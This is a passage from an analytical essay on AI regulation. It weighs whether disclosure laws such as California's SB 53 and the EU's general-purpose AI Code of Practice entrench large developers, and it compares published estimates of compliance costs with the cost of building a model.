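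Defenders point out that the final bill made it harder to extend the law to smaller developers. An earlier version let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Now the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must vote on them. That may not be much of an obstacle. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California passes hundreds of bills a year and could easily update the law. The group sees this as an advantage that a federal copy of SB 53 would lack, but the same flexibility makes small developers' exemption less certain.

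### Making current practice compulsory

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, endorsed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety frameworks (Anthropic, 2025). On this view, the law adds little burden for established developers and mainly stops them from withdrawing what they now publish.

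A developer might want to cut back its disclosures if competition intensified. Careful testing takes staff and time, and publishing a bad result may reduce sales. If one developer cuts back, the others have a reason to follow, even if all would have preferred to continue. Anthropic warned that companies could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes, and argued that a legal duty would let them compete without cutting back.

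Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, likewise said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to create a "level playing field". Most of the companies this affects are large. Even an incumbent unconcerned about small rivals may therefore support the law, to stop other large developers from saving money by disclosing less. That would still raise rivals' costs, and would most benefit the company that already discloses the most, but it would not keep new companies out of the market.

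How much SB 53 adds depends on what developers were already publishing. Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. These scores suggest that existing disclosure was patchy, though they do not measure compliance with SB 53, because the index covers more than the law requires. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that model cards varied widely in detail. The law therefore probably requires additional work from some large developers, which makes it less advantageous to incumbents as a group.

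A more serious objection is that a law based on the leaders' practices may make those practices the standard for everyone. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a compulsory safety document "akin to" the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies of other leading developers. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and for now that consensus is largely the incumbents'. A newcomer with an unusual design might have to describe its safety measures in categories that suit its competitors better. Dickinson saw this danger in letting dominant companies define best practice.

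Anthropic anticipated this objection, arguing that the law could standardise good practices "without setting them in stone". Because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and precautions, a newcomer could reject the leaders' approach and explain why. The same freedom lets a company comply with a weak framework. Firmer minimum standards could protect the public better, but they would also make it more likely that the incumbents' methods become compulsory.

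### What new companies can learn from the documents

Defenders also argue that disclosure can help new competitors. Incumbents know from experience which tests are useful, which safeguards fail and how much work each takes. Once they publish their frameworks and test results, a new company can study several examples before writing its own. Customers can also compare models without relying only on developers' advertising, which helps a newcomer with a safer product. Bommasani and colleagues expected such comparisons to produce a "race to the top" if outsiders could verify what the companies published.

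They also described benefits for companies that build on someone else's model. These companies can use a developer's account of its risks and safeguards to work out which precautions they still need to take. Warnings about one model can help the makers of others, because a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) often works on several models. Disclosure about training data could also reveal a competition problem, such as a data owner licensing its material to only one developer.

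Wiener's office published praise for SB 53 from several entrepreneurs, including the chief executives of Elicit and Scorecard. Both companies build products around AI models and are not trying to train frontier models. Their support suggests that some of the leading developers' customers want the disclosures, but it is weak evidence of the bill's effect on potential rivals. The senator's office also naturally chose favourable quotations.

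A new company that copies a framework still needs people to carry it out. If the framework commits the company to testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company needs biologists, specialists in adversarial testing and a secure place to work. Copying may also create a legal risk. A large frontier developer that promises tests and does not run them violates SB 53, and the law bars every frontier developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A small company might therefore do better to publish a modest framework that it can follow.

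Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models. Published results would help a start-up decide which tests were worth buying. It would still have to pay for them, so disclosure mostly saves it the expense of learning what to do.

The law also limits what rivals can learn. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. Incident reports are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries, but these will combine the reports and omit developers' names. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that agencies share anonymised findings with other developers who could benefit from them. A yearly summary may be too general, and arrive too late, to help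 a start-up fix a flaw that another developer has already reported. The EU gives competitors even less information, because a Model Report under its Code of Practice goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

This argument is in some tension with the claim that disclosure does incumbents little harm. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, but those competitors would then learn little from it. Both claims can be true if the leading developers understand one another's methods and newcomers do not. Disclosure would then leave competition among the leaders largely unchanged and give newcomers a modest advantage.

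### Computing power and talent

Defenders argue that the required documents cost a company that wants to train a frontier model very little compared with computing power and expert staff. The Economic Security Project, whose California campaign co-sponsored SB 53, said that a "tiny handful of corporate giants" held the critical infrastructure, and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the dominance of a few companies to the high cost of developing AI systems. If this is right, repealing the disclosure rules would create few new competitors.

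SB 53 is meant to reduce that larger barrier through CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that Wiener's office said would serve start-ups as well as researchers. If a model cost €500 million to build and compliance cost €1 million (both invented figures), public computing that saved a start-up just 1% of the building cost would be worth five times the cost of compliance. But SB 53 calls only for a group to plan the cluster, and the group won't be set up until the legislature provides the money. Until the cluster exists, it cannot offset any burden from the reporting rules.

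Disclosure rules can still hurt start-ups even if the cost of computing power is already a high barrier, partly because specialist staff may be harder to find than money. A start-up with three experts in model safety loses a third of that capacity if one of them spends the year on compliance, even if investors are willing to pay for more computing power. The computing barrier may also be falling. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. If building a model becomes much cheaper and compliance does not, compliance will make up a larger share of the cost of entering the market.

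The computing threshold in the state laws answers part of this objection. A company that can build a competitive model with less than 10^26 FLOP has no duties under those laws, so they mostly don't cover the cheapest models. The definition of a frontier developer also appears to protect start-ups that adapt existing models. It refers to computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model should not have to count the original training run. A start-up that does train a frontier model must already have raised a great deal of money just to pay for the computing.

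### Disclosure and licensing

A disclosure rule lets a developer release its model as soon as it has published the required documents, while a licensing rule makes it wait for permission. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law paper, describes licensing as a system in which an activity is unlawful until the applicant has proved otherwise, and predicts an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many new companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, acknowledges several analyses warning that approval could concentrate development in large organisations. This could happen, for example, if large firms successfully lobby for their own interests.

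The entry calculation shows why permission matters so much. With a disclosure rule, a company enters if its expected profit P is at least K + F, the cost of building the model plus the cost of complying. Now suppose that it must build the model before it applies for a licence, that it has a probability q of receiving one, and that a model without a licence earns nothing. It enters only if

q × P ≥ K + F

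If K is again €500 million and F is €1 million, a company with a 90% chance of approval needs an expected profit of about €557 million to enter, compared with €501 million under disclosure. If expected profits are again spread evenly up to €2.5 billion, the licensing rule deters about one in 35 of the companies that would otherwise have entered, compared with one in 2,000 under disclosure. An incumbent that knows the regulator well and has a 99% chance of approval needs only about €506 million.

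The defence based on computing costs does not work for licensing. A high computing cost, K, makes the cost of documents look small, but it also increases what a company loses if the regulator refuses permission. A decision before training starts would avoid wasting most of K, but the regulator could then keep the company out of the market. Delay adds to the cost either way. Licensing also gives officials the control over entry that Stigler thought industries would seek, so incumbents have more to gain from influencing those officials.

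Some rules fall between disclosure and licensing. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, without requiring developers to get permission first. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model already on the market. Both approaches make it less certain that a developer can sell what it has built, though developers of ordinary, low-risk models should have little to worry about.

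Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and calls for governments to have legal power to block or deter dangerous releases. The full proposal, Anthropic (2026), would not require a licence for every model, but would let an agency act against specified violations. One option is to make the agency go to court first. A missing independent evaluation would be one of those violations, and the agency could then stop the developer from releasing further models. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If evaluators are scarce, a new developer might have to wait while they work for established ones.

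The proposal covers only developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in a well-funded start-up before it had sold anything, and such a company may be the most likely new competitor. One of the proposal's optional safeguards would make the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards.

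## The argument that large developers gain by weakening the rules

A developer that can influence a law can try to avoid its burden altogether, rather than accept one that hurts its rivals more. People who stress this possibility expect capture in AI to produce weak laws or none, at the public's expense. The main study behind their view is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), in which Wei, Ezell and colleagues proposed a test for capture and asked experts what they feared.

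### What experts feared

Under this test, a policy outcome counts as capture if it harms the public interest and industry helped bring it about by influencing policymakers through an identifiable channel, such as lobbying. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture. Harm to the public interest is hard to judge because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts named 14 different goals, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm.

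Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or no rules. Their examples included weak requirements in binding law, exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and duties that fall on the companies deploying a model instead of the one that developed it.

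*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose technology and a second adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would. One plausible reason is that the first company does less about safety when the law makes its customer responsible. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance in the model.

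Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. A think-tank executive said developers were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not succeeded in commercialising their products. That reason is now out of date. An economist thought the idea made no sense when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. This objection is still good for frontier models but weak for the cheaper general-purpose models that the EU also regulates.

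The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, before California, New York or Illinois passed its law. The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show how common either kind of capture is. Most interviewees did not think capture had already happened in American AI policy.

The interviewees were more worried about how much influence companies had. The form of influence they raised most often, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards certain problems and solutions. Some were concerned that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House had in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required safety frameworks like those leading developers had already published. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

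Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI that year were with industry.

Academic capture, in which companies influence research by funding it or supplying computing power that universities lack, came up in ten interviews. Information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones, came up in nine. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A reporting law directly restricts information management, so a company that benefits from it has a reason to keep the required disclosures vague.

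### Tactics in the news and in the technology

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar tactics in press coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and recorded the mechanisms, along with any narrative used to justify them. They counted 249 instances. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also frequent.

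The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that colleagues had shared because the articles concerned regulation and capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Identifying the mechanisms also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

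Birhane and colleagues say that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". Many of the 249 instances would also fail Wei and colleagues' test. For example, the count includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, but a company can break a law without having influenced one. One narrative, found in seven articles, is that rules are unclear or inconsistent. A company may make that complaint out of self-interest and still be right. The study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics, and the common narratives it found are arguments for less regulation.

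AI companies develop privacy technologies, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended), and present them as answers to public concerns. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that these technologies also serve to influence the law. A developer might, for instance, tell legislators that its own tests already deal with a danger, so a binding standard is unnecessary. Even if the tests are good, a published safety framework can both inform the public and help persuade legislators to require nothing more.

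### How California's bill changed

California is a good place to test these claims because Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and legislative staff recorded many of the changes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the first fine could have reached $50 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, although developers can be fined even if no harm occurs.

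Some changes to SB 53 made it stricter. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly independent audits, and Wiener agreed to add them. In its analysis, the committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its transparency proposal. A large developer may have helped set the agenda here, but the threshold exempted companies smaller than Anthropic.

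By September, legislators had narrowed the bill in more than a dozen ways. The committee's second analysis says they did this "to address opposition concerns". The table shows some of the main differences between the two versions.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
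| Frontier developers below that threshold | No duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |
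| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The largest developers benefited from most of the September amendments, since the main duties would have applied to them under either threshold. Removing the audit requirement probably helped them most. A $10 million penalty would have been small for a company that earns billions, but an independent auditor might have found that the company was not following its own framework. The higher revenue threshold helped companies that earn between $100 million and $500 million a year. Frontier developers that earn less than $100 million had no duties in July but acquired a few light ones.

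The committee's explanation is good evidence that opponents influenced the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and several trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The opponents did not get everything they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two of the trade associations still objected to the whistleblower rules and to having to justify redactions. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. The July version had allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, but the September version allowed no time for any.

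It is harder to show that the changes harmed the public, though the case is strongest for the audits. Newsom's expert advisers wanted independent assessment, so removing the audits went against their report. The worry that too few qualified auditors existed was reasonable, but the committee had already set the start date at 2030 to give the market time to grow. Legislators may have preferred not to rely on a market that might never develop. Opponents kept audits out of American law only briefly, since Illinois passed its own requirement in 2026 that begins in 2028, two years before California's would have.

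### The drafts of the EU Code of Practice

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI late in their work on the AI Act and left the duties rather vague. The EU needed the details quickly, and the usual process for setting technical standards would have been too slow, so it chose a Code of Practice. Large companies had already lobbied over the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to describe how they tried, with support from major EU governments, to limit the rules for models that other applications depend on. The group campaigns against corporate influence, so it is not a neutral observer.

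Work on the Code began in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. Independent experts led the groups and wrote the drafts. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

The experts presented a third draft on March 11, 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) calls the draft's structure "more streamlined" than that of the earlier drafts. LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the draft had two commitments for all providers, 16 more for providers of systemic-risk models, and simpler copyright measures.

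Several civil-society groups thought the draft was too weak. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, criticised the experts for moving risks to fundamental rights into an optional category. The experts argued that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the GDPR, dealt with those risks better. CDT replied that existing laws do not cover the risks from general-purpose models. Another group, CAIDP, complained that the draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements".

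Copyright groups disagreed about the draft. In *EU Code of Practice for AI companies released as a watered-down draft*, the publishers' association STM said that every provision had become weaker. COMMUNIA (2025) called the draft a "mixed bag". It agreed that the transparency duties were weaker, but said that changes to two other copyright duties answered its concerns about users' rights. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that the draft still risked regulatory overreach.

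The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that large technology companies had better access than other participants to the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, and used it to weaken the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups named. The two groups also complained to the EU Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among consultants working on the Code (Euronews, 2025). Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker text.

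If these accounts are right, the companies had a clear way to influence the Code, but how much they changed it is less certain. Birhane and colleagues say the Code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The final safety chapter still requires a Model Report before release and, for the most urgent incidents, a report within two days. Those are substantial duties, and Meta refused to sign the Code. The evidence of weakening is therefore stronger for fundamental rights and transparency than for catastrophic risks.

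Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) later argued that the Digital Omnibus also reflected large companies' lobbying. But the Omnibus has little bearing on the rules for model providers, because it did not change their duties under the AI Act.

### How a voluntary code can favour the companies that shape it

A code can help the companies that influence it even if following it costs them almost nothing. In a hypothetical case, the drafters must choose between two safety tests. The first costs €1 million, and the leading developers already run it. The second costs €10 million and would find more dangerous faults. If the leading developers persuade the drafters to choose the first, they avoid spending €10 million and have no new costs. A new company that doesn't yet run the first test must pay €1 million or show that it complies in some other way, so a weak rule can also put newcomers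 at a disadvantage.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a similar strategy. The staffer said large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they can avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have to reach the same level.

Following the code can also give companies legal protection after something goes wrong, even though they helped to choose its measures. If a model causes harm because of a fault that only the €10 million test would have found, the developer can say that it ran the test in the code, which is evidence that it took reasonable care. A court need not accept this as a full defence, but the company is in a better position than one with no recognised standard to cite. The European Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

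The companies did not write the EU's Code alone. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Code gives providers considerable discretion over how they comply. As in California, this discretion helps newcomers with unusual methods as well as large developers that want to do less, so its effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines what providers submit.

### Other reasons for a weaker rule

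A narrower rule is sometimes a better one. SB 53's drafters merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so developers have one fewer term to interpret. They also added an exception for false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exception weakens the law, but it may also make employees more willing to write candidly about uncertain risks. Removing a duty can also be a reasonable compromise to get a bill passed, especially after a governor has vetoed a stricter one. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it concentrated on the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

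None of these explanations excludes industry influence. Legislators may compromise because companies have the power to block a bill, and a company may suggest a change that improves it. The EU's third draft displeased both publishers and the technology industry, but criticism from both sides does not mean it struck the right balance. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate continues.

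Governments may also weaken rules for reasons of their own. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that many policymakers have dismantled safety oversight because they fear that a rival power will dominate AI. Abiri thinks this is a mistake, but a government that makes it sincerely has not been captured. The US government's mission to the EU also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission. Here too, the government's own motives are hard to separate from company influence, because experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can beat China.

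Some smaller companies also want weaker rules. Two of those interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. Weak rules entrench the largest developers only if those developers gain more from them than their competitors do. That is likely for the American laws, which place most duties on the largest developers, so removing those duties would save them the most. In the EU, a weaker Code may also help small providers.

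### Safeguards against industry influence

Wei and colleagues think governments most urgently need more technical expertise of their own, along with well-funded universities and civil-society groups. Officials who can evaluate a model themselves do not have to rely on its developer to explain the risks. Public computing infrastructure would also help academics study large models without a company's support. Another proposal is to involve people from outside industry before anyone drafts a law, because the first draft determines much of what follows. The EU's experience suggests that including many participants is not enough if a few get better access. Consultation also takes time, a drawback when the technology changes quickly.

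The study suggests stricter ethics rules and better government salaries to deal with officials moving between government and industry. The ethics rules could also keep out people with the technical knowledge that governments need. Watchdogs, independent reviews of proposed rules and public advocates could guard against several kinds of influence at once. Most interviewees doubted that transparency about lobbying would be enough. One said that making lobbyists and policymakers disclose their meetings would have only a slight effect.

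European experts surveyed in several rounds for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) had similar doubts about leaving matters to industry. They strongly disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. To deal with concentrated power in the industry, they favoured public digital infrastructure and stricter antitrust rules.

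Auditors also need protection, because a company can influence them much as it influences officials. Wei and colleagues recommend funding that does not come from industry. The Illinois rules only partly secure auditors' independence, because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

Reporting rules are one of the proposed safeguards because they let officials check what companies tell them. California gave up some of that ability when it removed the audits. For risks from internal use, the state will have to rely on the developers' own summaries.

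## How much compliance costs compared with building a model

Published estimates of what AI rules cost a company range from about $16,000 a year to 17% of what it spends on a system. Much of the difference arises because the estimates cover different rules and different companies. Nearly all are forecasts that officials, consultants and campaigners made before the rule applied to anyone.

### An estimate for general-purpose models

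*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is the cost estimate that most closely matches the duties on model developers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published it in December 2023, when the EU's institutions were about to settle the text of the AI Act. It estimates the cost of tests by the developer's own staff, tests by outsiders, technical documentation, and a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures a company uses to check and record its own work.

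| | Model at 10^24 FLOP | Model at 10^25 FLOP | Model at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,300 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,200 | €137,900 | €410,200 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total cost of complying | €823,700 | €981,300 | €1,414,200 |
| Cost of building the model | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
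| Compliance as a share of both costs together | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The internal figure covers five extra people for three months. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two are specialists in adversarial testing on about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society could find. Their work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power.

The Future Society assumed that an external evaluation requires ten days of expert time a month at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and some help from the developer's staff. The evaluation lasts one month for the smallest model and three for the largest. The assumed chance of failing and needing a second evaluation is 10% for a model at 10^24 FLOP and 90% for one at 10^26 FLOP. One round for the largest model costs about €216,000, so the expected cost is €410,200 at an average of 1.9 rounds.

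Defenders of the rules can point out that compliance always accounts for less than 1.5% of the total cost. Under the entry condition set out earlier, an €824,000 compliance cost deters only a company that expects its model to earn less than €824,000 more than it costs to build, a thin margin on €61 million. Critics can answer that compliance takes up a share of the total about 19 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest. The largest model costs about 33 times as much to build but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance, so most of the compliance cost is roughly fixed.

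If two developers would otherwise earn the same return on what they spend, compliance costs leave the smaller one's return about 1.3 percentage points lower. That disadvantage is real, but small compared with the differences in computing power, talent and customers between two such companies.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The Future Society recommended stricter binding requirements for models at 10^24 FLOP than negotiators were then considering, and called the compliance costs "negligible". To avoid understating them, it used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones, and assumed that developers would need the new evaluators in addition to their existing testers.

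It was less cautious about the cost of building a model, and a high estimate of that cost makes the compliance share look small. It assumed a payroll of €41.4 million at every scale, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. That payroll is about two-thirds of the total cost of building the smallest model. A start-up with a payroll of €5 million would spend about €24 million on the same model, and its compliance share would be 3.3%.

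The Future Society also included the full price of the chips in each model's cost, reasoning that leading developers often have to buy their own. But a company can reuse chips. If the start-up spread its hardware costs over five models, each would cost about €8.9 million and compliance's share would rise to 8.4%. However, a start-up with such a small payroll is unlikely to pay San Francisco salaries, and halving the pay of the internal evaluation team brings the share back down to about 6.7%. Spreading the hardware costs of the largest model in the same way raises its share to only 0.3%.

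These variations use invented payrolls and hardware shares, but they show that the cost for small companies could exceed 1.34%. A cost of 7% or 8% could well determine whether a start-up builds a model. The smaller developer's relative disadvantage also grows, from about 19 times to more than 20.

The enacted law supports the opposite conclusion. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a clause in the European Parliament's June 2023 draft that never became law, because it was the most demanding text under consideration. The clause required every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's size, to involve independent experts in evaluating it and to set up a quality management system.

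Under the final Act, a model at 10^24 FLOP normally falls only under Article 53, which requires neither outside evaluation nor a quality management system. Removing all the evaluations cuts the compliance cost by €463,700, to €360,000. Removing the quality management system cuts it by about €330,000 more, leaving roughly €30,000 for documentation. Documentation would then cost 0.05% as much as building the model, and about 0.3% even for the start-up that builds a model for €8.9 million.

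The real figure must be higher, because The Future Society did not price Article 53's copyright policy or training summary. The €30,000 comes from an estimate for simpler AI products. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Article 55 requires evaluations much like those in the estimate. It also requires incident reporting and protection against theft, which the estimate does not list separately. A small provider of a systemic-risk model could therefore face most of the costs in the table and some that are not in it.

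### A reporting rule priced in hours

The United States came close to a national reporting rule in 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed it in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters every three months and answered follow-up questions within 30 days.

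The bureau expected that between zero and 15 companies would have to file the reports, and that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. If only five companies shared the same total, each would spend 1,000 hours.

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted the official figure. As an experiment, he asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He also cited Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, who had told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

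The table converts hours into dollars at two hourly rates and compares the results with the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million. The lower rate, $56.40, is an average across office staff, compliance officers and lawyers that California's economists used for a comparable task under the state's privacy law. The higher rate, about $148, is what Rinehart found that outside cybersecurity consultants charge.

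| Estimate | Hours per company | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bureau, with 15 companies | 333 | $18,800 to $49,300 | 0.004% to 0.010% |
| ChatGPT | 280 | $15,800 to $41,400 | 0.003% to 0.008% |
| Grok | 380 | $21,400 to $56,200 | 0.004% to 0.011% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $64,300 to $168,700 | 0.013% to 0.034% |
| Peko Wan | Not stated | $570,000 to $815,500 | 0.11% to 0.16% |

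The highest of these figures is more than 50 times the lowest, but all are below 0.2% of revenue. For a company with $5 million in revenue, though, the bureau's hours at the consultants' rate would cost 1% of revenue, and Wan's upper figure would be 16%. The proposed rule depended on technical thresholds, so a small company with a very large model or cluster could have had to report. A small company is also more likely to pay the higher rate, because without its own compliance officer it must hire one by the hour, which makes the same work cost about 2.6 times as much.

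None of the methods is strong. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It found one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Agencies often rely on one analyst's judgement. Several trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, but they had an interest in a high estimate because their members would have had to do the work.

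The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence. A chatbot in the role of a compliance officer has no records of what compliance required, and the highest of the three answers is four times the lowest. ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was below the bureau's and Grok's was only 14% above it, so Rinehart's conclusion that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did doesn't quite hold for this rule. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' as a gut check.

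Wan's company helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, so she is not an obvious source on a frontier developer's costs. At $148 an hour, her range works out to 3,900 to 5,500 hours of work for one company, which is about what the bureau expected for the whole industry. That could be right if a company had to build new systems for tracking its models and computing power, but Rinehart doesn't report a breakdown that would settle the question.

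The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, describes that order as the rule's main basis, though the rule also rested on the Defense Production Act. None of the estimates is based on reports that companies had filed.

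### Where "17%" and "€400,000" come from

People arguing about AI regulation often cite two much larger figures, that compliance adds 17% to the cost of AI and that it costs a small company €400,000. Both go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission.

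Renda and colleagues were pricing the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models did not yet exist. They took as their standard case an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated the yearly cost of five requirements:

| Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
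| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total compliance cost is 17.2% of €170,000. About €11,000 of it pays for 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, and the rest pays for additional staff, data and security tests. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate alone would raise the share to about 24%. The 17.2% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Allowing for existing practice and learning over time, Renda and colleagues expected the cost to be about 36% lower by 2025, or 11% of €170,000.

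The 17% figure does not carry over to a large model. If compliance cost €29,277 for The Future Society's €61 million model, it would be 0.05% of the total. Applying 17% instead gives more than €10 million, about 13 times The Future Society's whole estimate for a stricter set of duties.

The €400,000 figure is for a company with 100 employees that sells one high-risk product and has no quality management system. Setting one up and getting the product certified would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and maintenance would cost €71,400 a year. The first year would therefore cost between €264,400 and €401,450. These figures came largely from one expert on medical software at Philips. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop found them the most realistic.

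To adapt them to smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most items was fixed and that the other half grew with the number of staff:

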